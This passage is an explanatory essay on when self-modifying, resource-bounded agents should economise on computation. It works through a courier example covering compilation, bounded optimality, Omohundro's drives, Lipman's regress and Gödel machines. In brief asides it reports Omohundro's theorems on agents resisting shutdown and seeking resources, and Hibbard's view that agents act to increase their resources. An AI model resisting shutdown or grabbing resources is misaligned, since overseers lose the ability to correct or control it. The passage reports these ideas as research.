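Selective use saves less computation but loses no accuracy, because the rule is as accurate as the planner on easy deliveries. If hard deliveries become more common, selective use still does better than the planner alone until they make up about 89% of deliveries, whereas the rule alone does better only until they reach 47.5%.

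The table adds nothing to the initial 50 for developing the difficulty check. If developing it took another 20, the courier would need 62 deliveries to recover the 20, since selective use gains only 0.325 per delivery over the rule alone. The check must also be fairly reliable. If it missed a fifth of the hard deliveries and wrongly flagged a tenth of the easy ones, the average would fall to about 8.48, barely above the rule. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of the easy ones, the average would be about 8.34, and the courier would do better to drop the check and always follow the rule.

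Selective use requires the courier to keep its planner. On these figures, erasing the planner would be worthwhile only if its upkeep were more than 0.325 per delivery, and that threshold leaves out the planner's option value, the value of being able to choose later after learning more. The best lasting change may therefore be to keep the planner but use it less often. *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures* (Ogasawara and Russell, 1993) applies selective planning to an autonomous underwater vehicle, which compares the utility of carrying out its default plan with the value of the information it would get by planning further.

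### Compilation

The courier's rule comes from compilation, which replaces deliberation with its stored results. In *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, Russell (1989) classified the forms of knowledge an agent can act on, from fully declarative to fully compiled. Declarative knowledge describes the world, and the agent must reason from it to choose an action. For example, the courier might know how rain affects traffic on each road and that its customers prefer early deliveries. Compiled knowledge links a situation more directly to an action, as in "if it is dry, take the ring road".

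Compilation in Russell's sense converts knowledge from one form into a more efficient one that leads to at least approximately the same behaviour. Furcy (1999), summarising a later chapter by Russell and Wefald, explains why an agent might accept an approximation. A rule with complex conditions takes memory to store and time to match against what the agent perceives. The agent can keep rough rules as quick defaults and let more precise rules override them when there is time. Russell suggested that a system able to learn, use and convert between all the forms of knowledge might be more competent, efficient and flexible than one limited to a few of them.

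Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, worked out when compilation is worthwhile. They compare a system that computes each decision as it arises with one that looks up decisions in a table. The value of either system over its lifetime is

r × (EV − PC) − MC.

EV is the expected value of the system's decision in a single case, PC is the cost of the processing time in that case, and MC is the cost of memory. The factor r converts the value of one case into the present value of all the cases the system will handle. With a constant discount factor and an endless series of cases, r is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. The designer should compile if the table has the higher value. Subtracting one value from the other turns this into the condition

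r × [ (PC_compute − PC_compile) + (EV_compile − EV_compute) ] > MC_compile − MC_compute.

The left side is the discounted sum of computation saved plus change in decision quality, as in the formula for self-modification. The right side is the extra cost of memory. Heckerman and colleagues have no term for the cost of making the table, so their condition favours compilation too much when that cost is large. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* (posted online in 2013) acknowledges that building a good decision model takes substantial effort, though people can then reuse it. It also gives a different reason to compile, which is that people can carry out simple rules themselves. This helps teams that must make life-and-death decisions quickly and don't want to leave them to a machine.

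Heckerman and colleagues apply their criterion to a simple diagnostic problem. A decision maker has to choose whether to act, and acting is right only if some hypothesis is true. For example, a physician might be deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, where delay does more harm if the patient is having one. Each piece of evidence is either present or absent and has a weight that measures how strongly it supports or counts against the hypothesis. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the decision maker can add the weights and act when the total passes a threshold.

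The computing system adds up all the weights in each new case. The compiled system uses only n pieces of evidence and stores the right decision for every combination of them. Looking up a decision is fast, but the table needs 2^n entries, so a designer wants to include only the most useful evidence. Heckerman and colleagues suggest adding one piece at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the table's net value, and stopping when no single addition helps. They warn that this search can stop too soon and propose looking several additions ahead, much as a blinkered policy accounts for computations beyond the next one.

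A small table loses less expected value when a few pieces of evidence are strong. In that case, a table using about 16 pieces of evidence, with 65,536 entries, lost less than 1% of the expected value of the decisions. When most of the evidence was weak, holding the loss to 1% took about 50 pieces and 2^50 entries, which would fill about 140 terabytes at one bit each. These figures come from assumed patterns of evidence, and Heckerman and colleagues had not yet tested the method on data from a real field. They expected harder problems to increase both the need to compile and the memory required.

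Storing a tree of questions in place of a full table can save memory. The physician might treat immediately if one sign is present, and look for a second sign only if the first is absent. Each branch ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so the tree needn't store every combination of signs. Horvitz (1989), in *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions Under Bounded Resources*, recommends combining compiled actions with deliberation and metareasoning in one agent.

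### Bounded optimality

An agent could keep improving its procedure one change at a time, but it would need some standard for the best result it could reach. Bounded optimality provides one. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian define it as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run.

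**E** is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in those environments. Argmax selects the program with the highest value. The formula has no separate term for computing time because V already includes the consequences of any delay. For example, a chess program that computes for too long loses on time, which lowers its value.

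Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is always achievable in principle. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite, though enormous, number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Finding such a program is harder than showing that one exists, and Russell and Subramanian prove their results for much simpler programs.

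In their simplest model, a program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures. Each procedure i takes time t_i to recommend an action, and its quality q_i is the expected reward from taking that action immediately. After running the whole sequence, the agent follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure in it. If each unit of time costs c, the value of the program is

(highest q_i in the sequence) − c × (total running time of the sequence).

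If a sequence contains several procedures, the agent will follow only the best of them, so it could remove the others and save their running time without changing its action. The best program is therefore the single procedure with the highest q_i − c·t_i. For the courier, that is the rule, which scores 8.5 − 0.1 = 8.4. The planner scores 7.5, and running both gives 9.5 − 2.1 = 7.4.

Selective use scores 8.725, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the programs in this model run the same sequence every time and cannot check whether a delivery is hard before choosing a procedure. If the courier's machine can also run programs with such a check, the rule is no longer bounded optimal. Whether a program is bounded optimal therefore depends on both the environment and the other programs the machine can run.

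### Why the standard applies to programs

One could instead judge each decision separately by whether the agent used the best possible deliberation for it. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's Type II rationality this way. They object that finding the best deliberation for a decision may take more computation than making the decision, so no program may be able to find it every time.

The courier would meet this standard only if it averaged 8.925. No program can do that if it must spend 0.2 to find out which kind of delivery it faces. An observer who already knew that a delivery was easy could call the check a waste of 0.2, but the courier cannot skip it there without also skipping it on hard deliveries, where it is worthwhile. Judging whole programs allows for this, because a program must use one method in every situation it meets. The two standards are the same only for an agent designed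 to make a single decision in a single situation.

Choosing among programs can also change what is rational in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. When players with unlimited resources play a fixed number of rounds, they betray each other in the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If each machine has fewer internal states than a bound that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

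### When the deadline is uncertain

A single procedure is no longer always best when the agent doesn't know how long it has. Suppose a deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if no procedure has finished by then. A quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, while a slower one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5. If the agent runs them in that order, it has the quick answer from 2 to 7 seconds and the better answer after that. This program's expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

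Running the slower procedure alone is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so running the quick one first makes no difference here. But if the quick procedure had quality 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and be the better program. The quick answer protects the agent against an early deadline but delays the slower answer.

Russell and Subramanian tested this idea in a simulated mail-sorting machine that reads the postcode on each letter. The machine could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. Letters arrived at unpredictable times, and the machine had to dispatch or reject each one before the next arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The result supports keeping several procedures of different speeds,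 but it comes from a simulation whose designers knew the accuracy of every network and the pattern of arrivals.

An agent that modifies itself may not know how much time pressure it will face. Russell and Subramanian show that it can prepare for this by running a series of programs, each the best for a fixed deadline twice as long as the previous program's. For any pattern of deadlines, the series on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program for that pattern on the original machine. The agent still needs to know when to stop, either from a signal that the deadline has arrived or from a target for how good its answer should be.

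### When the agent has to learn

An agent usually has to estimate the quality of its procedures from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best possible one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is off by at most ε_q, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. The error ε_q counts twice because the agent may overestimate the program it chooses and underestimate a better one. The courier's rule beats its planner by 0.9, so the courier will still choose correctly between them if its estimate of each one's value is off by less than 0.45.

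This result assumes that the environment stays the same and that the learning happens outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian leave open what happens when the agent does its own learning. They suggest that if its program is too small, it may have no largely stable bounded-optimal program to settle on. It would have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself whenever its program became obsolete. Such an agent has fewer decisions in which to make up for what it loses by making each change. If the courier expected to replace its rule after 40 deliveries, it would gain only 36 from the change, less than the 50 it would lose in making it.

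## The argument that bounded agents will economise on computation

Whether the courier should adopt its rule for good depends on how many deliveries lie ahead and how many of them will be hard. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, makes a claim that needs no such figures. He argues that almost any agent able to change itself will try to use its resources more efficiently, whatever its goal. The argument has three premises:

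- Almost every goal takes resources to pursue, and an agent with more of them can usually pursue it better.
- An agent pays for an efficiency improvement once and benefits from it ever after.
- The agent can change its own program, can foresee what a change would do, and takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

Such an agent has a reason to look for improvements even if nobody designed it to. Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning that the agent will act on it unless its goals explicitly contradict it. The resources he means are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and a more efficient agent gets more utility from the same amounts. For example, most computers move data between a large main memory and a small, fast cache over a link with limited capacity. An agent might keep its data compressed in main memory and expand it in the cache,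 an improvement that Omohundro thinks human programmers would find too complicated to make.

Omohundro adds that an improvement is worth more the sooner the agent makes it. If the courier has 1,000 deliveries ahead and doesn't discount, adopting the rule now is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 50 = 850, while adopting it after 200 deliveries is worth 670.

### Dividing resources between the parts of an agent

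An efficient agent also has to decide how much memory, time and energy each of its parts should get. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, starts with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. A program with more memory can usually run faster because it can store more of its answers, but each extra unit tends to save less time than the one before.

Let S be the total memory, T₁(x) the running time of the first program when it has x units, and T₂(S − x) the running time of the second when it has the rest. The total running time is lowest where a small transfer of memory in either direction makes no difference, which is where both programs speed up at the same rate:

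T₁′(x) = T₂′(S − x).

Suppose the courier has 30 units of memory. Its planner takes 400/x seconds with x units, and its address search takes 100/y seconds with y units. An equal split gives a total of 33.3 seconds. Extra memory would then speed up the planner by about 1.8 seconds per unit and the address search by only 0.4, so the courier should move some memory from the search to the planner. The best split is 20 units for the planner and 10 for the search, which brings the total down to 30 seconds. With that split, extra memory would save one second per unit in either the planner or the search.

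Omohundro generalises this into a resource balance principle. A resource is best allocated when a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every part of the system. He applies this to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to the accuracy of each computation in a program. The principle also guides what an agent remembers. A lesson about tigers that might save its life is worth storing in full, while less useful memories can be compressed, merged into a general model or forgotten. An agent very short of memory might even delete rarely used parts of its utility function.

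Under this principle, the planner should get memory and time only while they add at least as much there as they would elsewhere. If even its first unit adds less, it should get none. The principle is less reliable when a part needs a minimum amount to be useful. A planner that needs 12 units of memory just to hold a street map gains nothing from the first 11, so an agent that moves memory one unit at a time might never give it any. The one-step formula fails in the same way when two checks are useful only together.

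### Rationally-shaped systems

Balance determines how an agent should divide its resources, but not what kind of agent it should be. Omohundro addresses the second question by defining a rationally-shaped system as a limited system that a fully rational shaper has chosen for some purpose. In his account, evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, AI researchers shape programs to behave well, and a self-improving system shapes its own later versions.

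The shaped system is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. When it receives sensation S_t in state x_t, it moves to the state T(S_t, x_t). In state x_t it takes the action A(x_t). The shaper chooses the functions A and T by solving

argmax Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)), over all pairs (A, T) in C, summed over all sequences of sensations.

U is the shaper's utility for a sequence of sensations, and P is the probability the shaper assigns to that sequence given the system's actions. C is the class of systems that the available computing resources allow. Omohundro's definition is close to bounded optimality, since both define the best program as the best one the machine can run, but his also specifies who selects the program.

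As C grows to include systems with more computing power, the best choice changes. Omohundro gives a simple environment for each of the early stages.

| Architecture | How the system acts | An environment where it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always does the same thing | A line with food at the left end and shocks at the right |
| Stimulus and response | Reacts to its present sensation | A grid with food in the middle and shocks around the edge, where the system can sense which side of the middle it is on |
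| Simple learning | Estimates a few unknown quantities and then uses them | Two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities |
| Deliberation | Reasons from models of the world | One of many complex worlds, with too little memory to store the best actions for all of them |

Metareasoning and self-improvement come later, and are worthwhile only for a system that lasts long enough. A system at the top of the scale can compute the fully rational action, so it doesn't need to improve itself.

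Deliberation is part of this progression because it saves memory. Stored responses take up memory for every world the system might find itself in, whereas reasoning takes time only in the world it does find. Suppose a courier might be sent to any of ten cities. A table of the best routes takes 1,000 units of memory per city, a street map takes 50, and a planner that can use any of the maps takes 200. The tables would need 10,000 units, but the maps and planner need only 700. A courier with 1,000 units can therefore be ready for all ten cities only by planning. So an agent that economises on computation may deliberate more, because doing so can save memory.

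The expected utility of the best system a shaper can produce never falls as computing resources grow, because the system can leave spare resources unused. This utility usually rises steeply at first and then levels off. If supplying the resources takes away some utility, the shaper should add more until the next unit would add no more utility than it takes away. In a simple enough niche, that point comes early, which may help explain why small-brained insects persist alongside mammals.

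The courier can apply the same reasoning to its planning. Suppose it starts from the rule's answer, worth 8.5 on average, and can improve it through up to five stages of planning. The stages add 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which brings the answer's value up to the full planner's 9.5. If running each stage also subtracts 0.4 from that value, the courier should run only the first, because the second would add only 0.25.

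### Designing the motive in

Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, also connect limited resources with a motive to use less of them. They consider energy, time and input (the data a machine takes in). Input is limited because a machine can't observe everything and has to choose what to attend to. In their terms, a machine is efficient if it reduces its use of energy and effective if it reduces its use of time. It learns by compressing its input into a shorter description, and curiosity is the drive to find observations that will let it do so.

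According to this argument, a machine that finishes tasks faster and with less energy often earns higher rewards. It also has more time and energy left for later tasks and for exploring, which may teach it how to save still more.

Omohundro expects the motive to economise to arise by itself, whereas Steunebrink and colleagues want designers to build it in as an intrinsic motivation, something the machine pursues for its own sake. They call a machine's behaviour acceptable if its resource use stays within set limits, and argue that the machine should be driven to do better than those limits require. A machine whose only goal is to meet a deadline has no reason to finish early unless it can use the spare time for something else. Their paper therefore gives good reasons to want the motive, but it is weak evidence that machines will acquire it without being designed to.

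Steunebrink and colleagues distinguish finding a better sequence of actions from performing the same sequence with less effort. Someone who has just learnt to tie shoelaces might take ten seconds at first and cut that to three by practising, without learning anything new about knots. Their system, AERA, does something similar. It looks for chains of models that have proved useful and reliable, compiles them into code, and moves the originals to disk, where it can retrieve them if the compiled version doesn't work properly. This uses more disk space but saves time and working memory, which are scarcer.

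This kind of translation should leave the system's choices unchanged, so it only removes waste. But it takes effort and produces code that is hard to inspect, so Steunebrink and colleagues reserve it for proven skills. They describe a design but give no measurements of how much it saves.

### Learning what computing power is worth

To apply any of these rules, an agent has to know how more or less computing would change its results. Hibbard explains in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent with limited resources cannot work out what it would decide with greater resources, at least not in time, because the simulation would be too slow to keep up with events. Hibbard's self-modelling agent instead learns from its own history how the amount of computing affects its results.

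At each step the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and assigns a utility u between 0 and 1 to its history so far, h. At step t, it chooses its next action as follows:

1. For each past action, taken at step i, it calculates how well things have gone since. This value is [ Σ γ^(j−i) · u(h_j) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), summed from j = i to t, where γ is the discount factor. The division scales up a short record to estimate the value of an endless one.
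2. It adds these values to its history as if it had observed them.
3. It looks for the program that best explains the enlarged history, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability.
4. It uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has been getting a utility of 0.5 at every step. It buys more memory, and its utilities from then on are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The value of the purchase is (0.5 + 0.54 + 0.567) / 0.271, or about 5.9, compared with 5 for a steady 0.5. If this keeps happening, the agent will learn to expect a high value from buying memory.

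An agent can learn that extra memory helps without understanding how. Benja Fallenstein made this point in a message to which Hibbard (2015) replied. If an agent's score rises significantly with every hardware upgrade, a model far too small to simulate the real world can still predict that another upgrade will raise it. Hibbard's example is chess, where a program's rating rises with its search depth regularly enough to predict how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it.

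Hibbard designed the method to value increases in computing power, but an agent could use it just as well to learn what happens when it computes less. The method depends on experience with similar changes, so it offers little guidance on a first, radical one. It can also mislead an agent whose upgrades coincided with easier tasks. The computation needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a bounded agent would have to approximate that step too.

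### Whether computation costs the agent anything

Omohundro's argument applies to computation only if computing uses up something the agent values. The utility function in his formula ranks sequences of sensations and has no term for computing, so computing matters to the agent only through its effects, such as a late delivery or a flat battery. If the courier's goal concerns only deliveries and its employer pays for the servers, the bill gives the courier no reason to think less.

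A chess program that has two minutes for each move, runs on its own computer, and has no other use for the time or the computer gains nothing by stopping early. A more efficient search would let it search deeper, but it would still compute for the full two minutes. Steunebrink and colleagues similarly point out that energy matters for a roaming robot with a battery but need not matter for a machine plugged into the wall.

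Computing might also come to need much less energy. Omohundro explains that the unavoidable energy use comes from erasing information, so a computation that keeps enough information to run backwards could in principle use very little. It would still take time and memory that could be used for other things.

Some unusual goals are exceptions to the premise that agents will try to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Neither is an exception to the claim that agents will economise, since the first would economise more than any other.

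### A shaper with limits of its own

The shaper in Omohundro's definition is fully rational, so it can compare every system in the class C and pick the best. An agent that modifies itself has to do its own shaping with whatever computing power it can spare, so it will usually have to settle for the best change it finds. Omohundro does consider shapers that are part of the system they shape, and remarks that an effective shaper can be simpler than its product. Evolution supports this, since it produced brains without modelling anything. But it did so by discarding an enormous number of failures, and a single agent can't do that to itself unless it tests changes on copies.

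Omohundro thinks self-improving systems will remove their weaknesses more thoroughly than evolution does. Evolution removes only weaknesses that cause trouble in situations that actually arise. In his Singularity Summit talk, he describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. Birds did not evolve around such bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. A self-improving system, he argues, will consider all possible situations in advance and try to remove every weakness it finds. But a bounded agent can't consider all possible situations. It can look for weaknesses in situations it meets often or can foresee with little computation, and it may keep weaknesses that appear only in others.

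In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says that a system will have an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. Because a bad change can do lasting harm, he also expects such systems to deliberate carefully and study themselves in detail before changing anything. An agent may therefore need to do much more computation for a while to reduce the amount it does later.

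In a set of slides, Omohundro proposes, as a conjecture, that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind for their computing resources. The results he lists as theorems concern other matters, such as seeking resources and resisting shutdown. They also assume that the mind is outside its environment, which isn't true of a system that runs on physical hardware and can rewrite itself.

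### What happens to the savings

An agent that removes waste may not compute less overall, because it can use the computation it saves to deliberate further, and often should. Suppose the courier reduces the computing that each of its five planning stages needs, while the price of computing stays the same. The table shows how many stages it should then run and their total cost, excluding the 0.1 for the rule.

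| Cost per stage | Stages worth running | Total cost of planning | Average value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 8.50 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 8.95 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 9.20 |
| 0.12 | 3 | 0.36 | 9.35 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 | 9.50 |

When the computation needed for each stage of planning falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the courier goes from not planning to running one stage, so it uses more computation in total. When the requirement falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the courier plans twice as far for the same total. Total computation drops well below that level only near the bottom of the table, where the courier has no more useful planning to do. Economists call this increased use a rebound effect, and it can occur whenever people or machines do more of something because it takes fewer resources.

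Cheaper hardware strengthens the effect, because the courier then runs more stages, each taking as many computing steps as before. This agrees with Omohundro's progression, in which systems become more deliberative as computing gets cheaper or more plentiful.

Steunebrink and colleagues plan for their machine to use time saved in one activity for another, so it never needs to be idle. It works on its users' goals when it has any, and explores under supervision when it doesn't. When nobody can supervise it, it disconnects from the outside world, goes back over events it has not yet processed, and compiles its skills. Hibbard also gives a reason for an agent to compute more. He expects an agent with limited resources to act to increase them, because better approximations will help it get more utility.

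### What the argument predicts

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the word "drive" and argues that the behaviours Omohundro describes should be called actions. This wording is useful because it makes clear that the prediction depends on comparing expected utilities in each case. An agent will economise if computing uses up something it values, it expects to make enough similar decisions for the savings to outweigh the resources used to make the change, and it can estimate the effects well enough to tell a gain from a loss. If any of these conditions is not met, the agent may leave even obvious waste alone.

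Where the conditions hold, the prediction is most reliable for changes that remove waste, because the agent needs only a rough estimate of the saving. To decide whether to replace its planner with an approximate rule, the agent must also estimate how often the rule will be wrong and how much each error will matter.

The argument leaves open whether total deliberation will rise or fall, which depends on how much useful thinking the agent has left to do. An agent whose decisions are mostly routine will soon run out of useful thinking and will keep most of the computation it saves for other purposes. One that faces hard problems, like the chess program, can go on using the saved computation to search more deeply. If the price of computing rises, both should deliberate less. An agent that finds another use for its processor should also deliberate less, even if the price stays the same.

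The argument also does not imply that the agent will get rid of its planner, which may be worth maintaining even if the agent seldom uses it.

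## The cost of deciding what to change

In the earlier examples, the courier knew it would lose 50 by finding, testing and installing its rule. But an agent usually has to decide whether to look for a better procedure before it knows whether one exists. Searching uses the time and memory that the agent hopes to save, and so does working out how long to search.

Suppose an hour of searching costs the courier 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of turning up an improvement worth 0.1 per delivery. With 1,000 deliveries ahead, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10, so the courier should search. With 400 ahead, the expected gain is only 4, so the courier should continue its deliveries without searching.

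The estimated chance of success may be wrong. If the true chance were one in 25, an hour's search would gain only 4, even with 1,000 deliveries ahead. A courier that considers the two chances equally likely would give up at most 0.5 to find out which is right, because half the time the answer would save it from a loss of 1. But the 0.5 figure assumes the two chances are equally likely, and checking that assumption would take more time.

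### Three parables and a boundary

The blogger nostalgebraist describes this regress through three parables in a post on "embedded self-justification". In the first, an agent spends a lot of its resources on one computation, for which its best algorithm takes on the order of N^n steps. It diverts some resources to algorithm design and almost immediately finds a method that takes N^(n−1) steps. If N is 1,000, the new method is roughly a thousand times as fast.

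In the second parable, the agent has built a "meta-decision-procedure" that it uses to decide when to do such design work. Running this procedure also uses resources, so the agent soon improves it too. By the third parable, the agent is several levels further up, designing procedures for improving the procedures that improve its procedures. It has not moved in the outside world for a very long time, and a fast, stupid predator eats it.

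After each parable, nostalgebraist asks whether the agent could have anticipated the outcome and acted on that knowledge. The agent had much the same reason to go up a level each time, which was that the last round of improvement had worked. An agent therefore can't tell when to stop from past success alone.

The post then divides an agent's picture of its situation into an interior, which contains everything the agent examines and tries to improve, and a boundary, which contains whatever it uses without having tested it against alternatives. For example, a business might review its projects and also review how well those reviews work. If nobody checks the second kind of review, it belongs to the boundary. The business could start checking it, but then nobody would examine the new checks. Limited resources force the agent to stop somewhere, so its justification for any use of its time eventually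 rests on something it has never examined.

One commenter objected that an agent with a single general decision procedure can apply it to the procedure itself, and needs no separate level. nostalgebraist doubted that this removes the problem, because any procedure that works in general must contain many smaller parts that make small choices without consulting the whole. An agent that tried to justify each of its quick choices by slow reasoning would build up a growing backlog, because it makes such choices faster than it can check them.

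An unexamined procedure may still be a good one. The courier's habit of searching for an hour a month might be close to ideal, even if the courier could never show that it was. So the regress is a more direct threat to an agent's ability to know that it is using its resources well than to its ability to use them well.

### What Lipman proved

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to model people for whom choosing takes time and effort. They would assume that such a person picks the best decision procedure, taking into account the time and effort it requires. But someone who can't easily find the best action may not easily find the best procedure either, or the best procedure for choosing procedures, and so on. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage wondered whether a theory of rational choice could allow for the effort of thinking without running into paradox. Lipman (1991),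 in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that this regress need not make such models inconsistent.

In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take either $100 or an amount f(1), which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows this rule but not what it implies. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both $0 and $200 as possible values of f(1), although one is logically impossible. Computing then means ruling out the impossible cases.

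He builds the agent's decision problem in levels:

1. D₀ is the set of actions, and S₀ describes what the agent is unsure of about them. Here S₀ covers whether the number is prime.
2. D₁ contains every procedure that either acts at once or first runs computations about S₀. The agent may be unsure about these procedures too, such as whether its calculator can handle a 500-digit number. Adding this uncertainty gives S₁.
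3. D₂ adds procedures that investigate S₁, for instance by first consulting a book of algorithms. These bring further uncertainty, and so on.

Lipman looks for a level at which this stops, so that D = D(S). At that point D contains every way of reducing the uncertainty in S, and S describes all the agent's uncertainty about the options in D. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is not always enough, because an agent could have a procedure that uses a new computation from each level in turn. That procedure doesn't belong to any of the numbered levels.

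Lipman therefore uses transfinite numbers to continue the construction beyond all the finite levels. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a point where D = D(S). The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can resolve, though the limit can be very large. The infinite sequence of finite levels is enough if the agent can run only a bounded number of computations, each has finitely many possible results, and each draws on finitely many levels. A physical machine with a deadline would plausibly meet these conditions.

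The modeller uses the levels to make sure that no option is missing, and the agent never has to think through them. Lipman argues that once every option is included, we can only assume that the agent takes the one it perceives as best, because its perception already covers every way it could improve that perception. An economist can therefore model a bounded agent as choosing the best procedure, as long as "best" means best as the agent perceives it.

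This is much less than an agent needs to decide how long to search. The proof shows that a suitable D and S exist without showing how to construct them, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. A courier convinced that no better rule exists would satisfy Lipman's condition even though it would never look for one. Lipman also remarks that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent can never resolve all the uncertainty it faces, and nostalgebraist's boundary still holds.

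### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but does so only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Requiring proof is stricter than relying on the agent's own perception.

The machine starts with an ordinary method for its task and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, the contents of its own memory, its environment, the cost of its instructions and actions, and its utility function. It then works as follows:

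1. The proof searcher derives theorems from the axioms. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or delete a theorem it no longer needs, but it has no way to insert a false step.
2. The searcher also writes candidate programs, each of which would rewrite some or all of the machine. The change could include the searcher.
3. For each candidate, it looks for a proof that expected utility is higher if the machine runs the candidate now than if it carries on with its present program, which would keep searching for alternatives.
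4. If it finds such a proof, it runs the candidate.

Utility usually means the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, and wasted time reduces it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The reward is 1/t, where t is the time taken to produce and verify the first proof.

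The comparison in step 3 deals with the regress. Suppose the courier is a Gödel machine with 100 deliveries ahead, and has found a program that gains 0.9 per delivery but deletes the proof searcher. If the courier keeps searching, then after 20 more deliveries it will find a program that gains 1.225 per delivery. Ignoring installation, switching now is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and waiting is worth 1.225 × 80 = 98, so the courier shouldn't switch. A program that gains the same 0.9 but keeps the searcher is worth 0.9 × 20 + 98 = 116, so the courier should run it immediately.

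In his optimality theorem, Schmidhuber states that if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes in this way is globally optimal, meaning that running the new program now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short because the value of waiting already includes everything the searcher might find later. The machine can use the same test to judge changes to the searcher and to the test itself, so it doesn't need another procedure.

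### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only to switches that the machine makes, and it may never make one. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. The usefulness of some switches may be among these unprovable truths, and a Gödel machine would have to ignore those switches even with unlimited computing power.

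A machine with limited computing power may also run out of time before it finds an existing proof. Schmidhuber's suggested searcher tries programs that write proofs and divides its time among them according to their prior probability. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share, a 100-bit program gets about one part in 10^30. A proof that this program could write in one second might then take the searcher about 10^30 seconds to find. The searcher is efficient in the sense that this delay is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the constant can be enormous.

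The designer initially decides how to divide the machine's time between its task and the proof search. The theorem doesn't show that this division is good. If the machine spends half its time on a search that finds nothing, it loses that time for its task, and it can change the division only after proving that the change would help.

The axioms may also be wrong about the world. If the courier's axioms imply that a quarter of deliveries are hard when half are, it could prove that the ring-road rule improves on the planner and install it even though the planner does better. The axioms can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't need certainty about the traffic, but they have to specify how evidence bears on expected utility. A courier that had seen a rule work 200 times could not act on that record unless its axioms let it turn the record into a proof.

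No one has built a full Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent named after it, evaluates its changes with tests instead of proofs.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher will make further changes based on later proofs. To value the future accurately, it may need to show that those proofs can be trusted. This is surprisingly hard, even when the new version reasons exactly as the old one does.

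Suppose the machine reasons in a formal system T and is considering a successor that will take an action only if T proves the action is good. The machine would like to argue that whatever the successor does will be good, because it will have proved as much. For that argument, T has to be able to prove the following for each possible action b:

If T proves that b is good, then b is good.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits how far a machine that reasons in a formal system T can trust its successor's proofs in T. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T can already prove P. So T can prove "if T proves this action is good, then it is good" only for actions it can already prove good. If T could prove such a statement for every P, including false ones such as 0 = 1, it would prove those as well and be inconsistent. The machine can check a particular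 proof once it has it, but it can't approve in advance all the proofs its successor might find.

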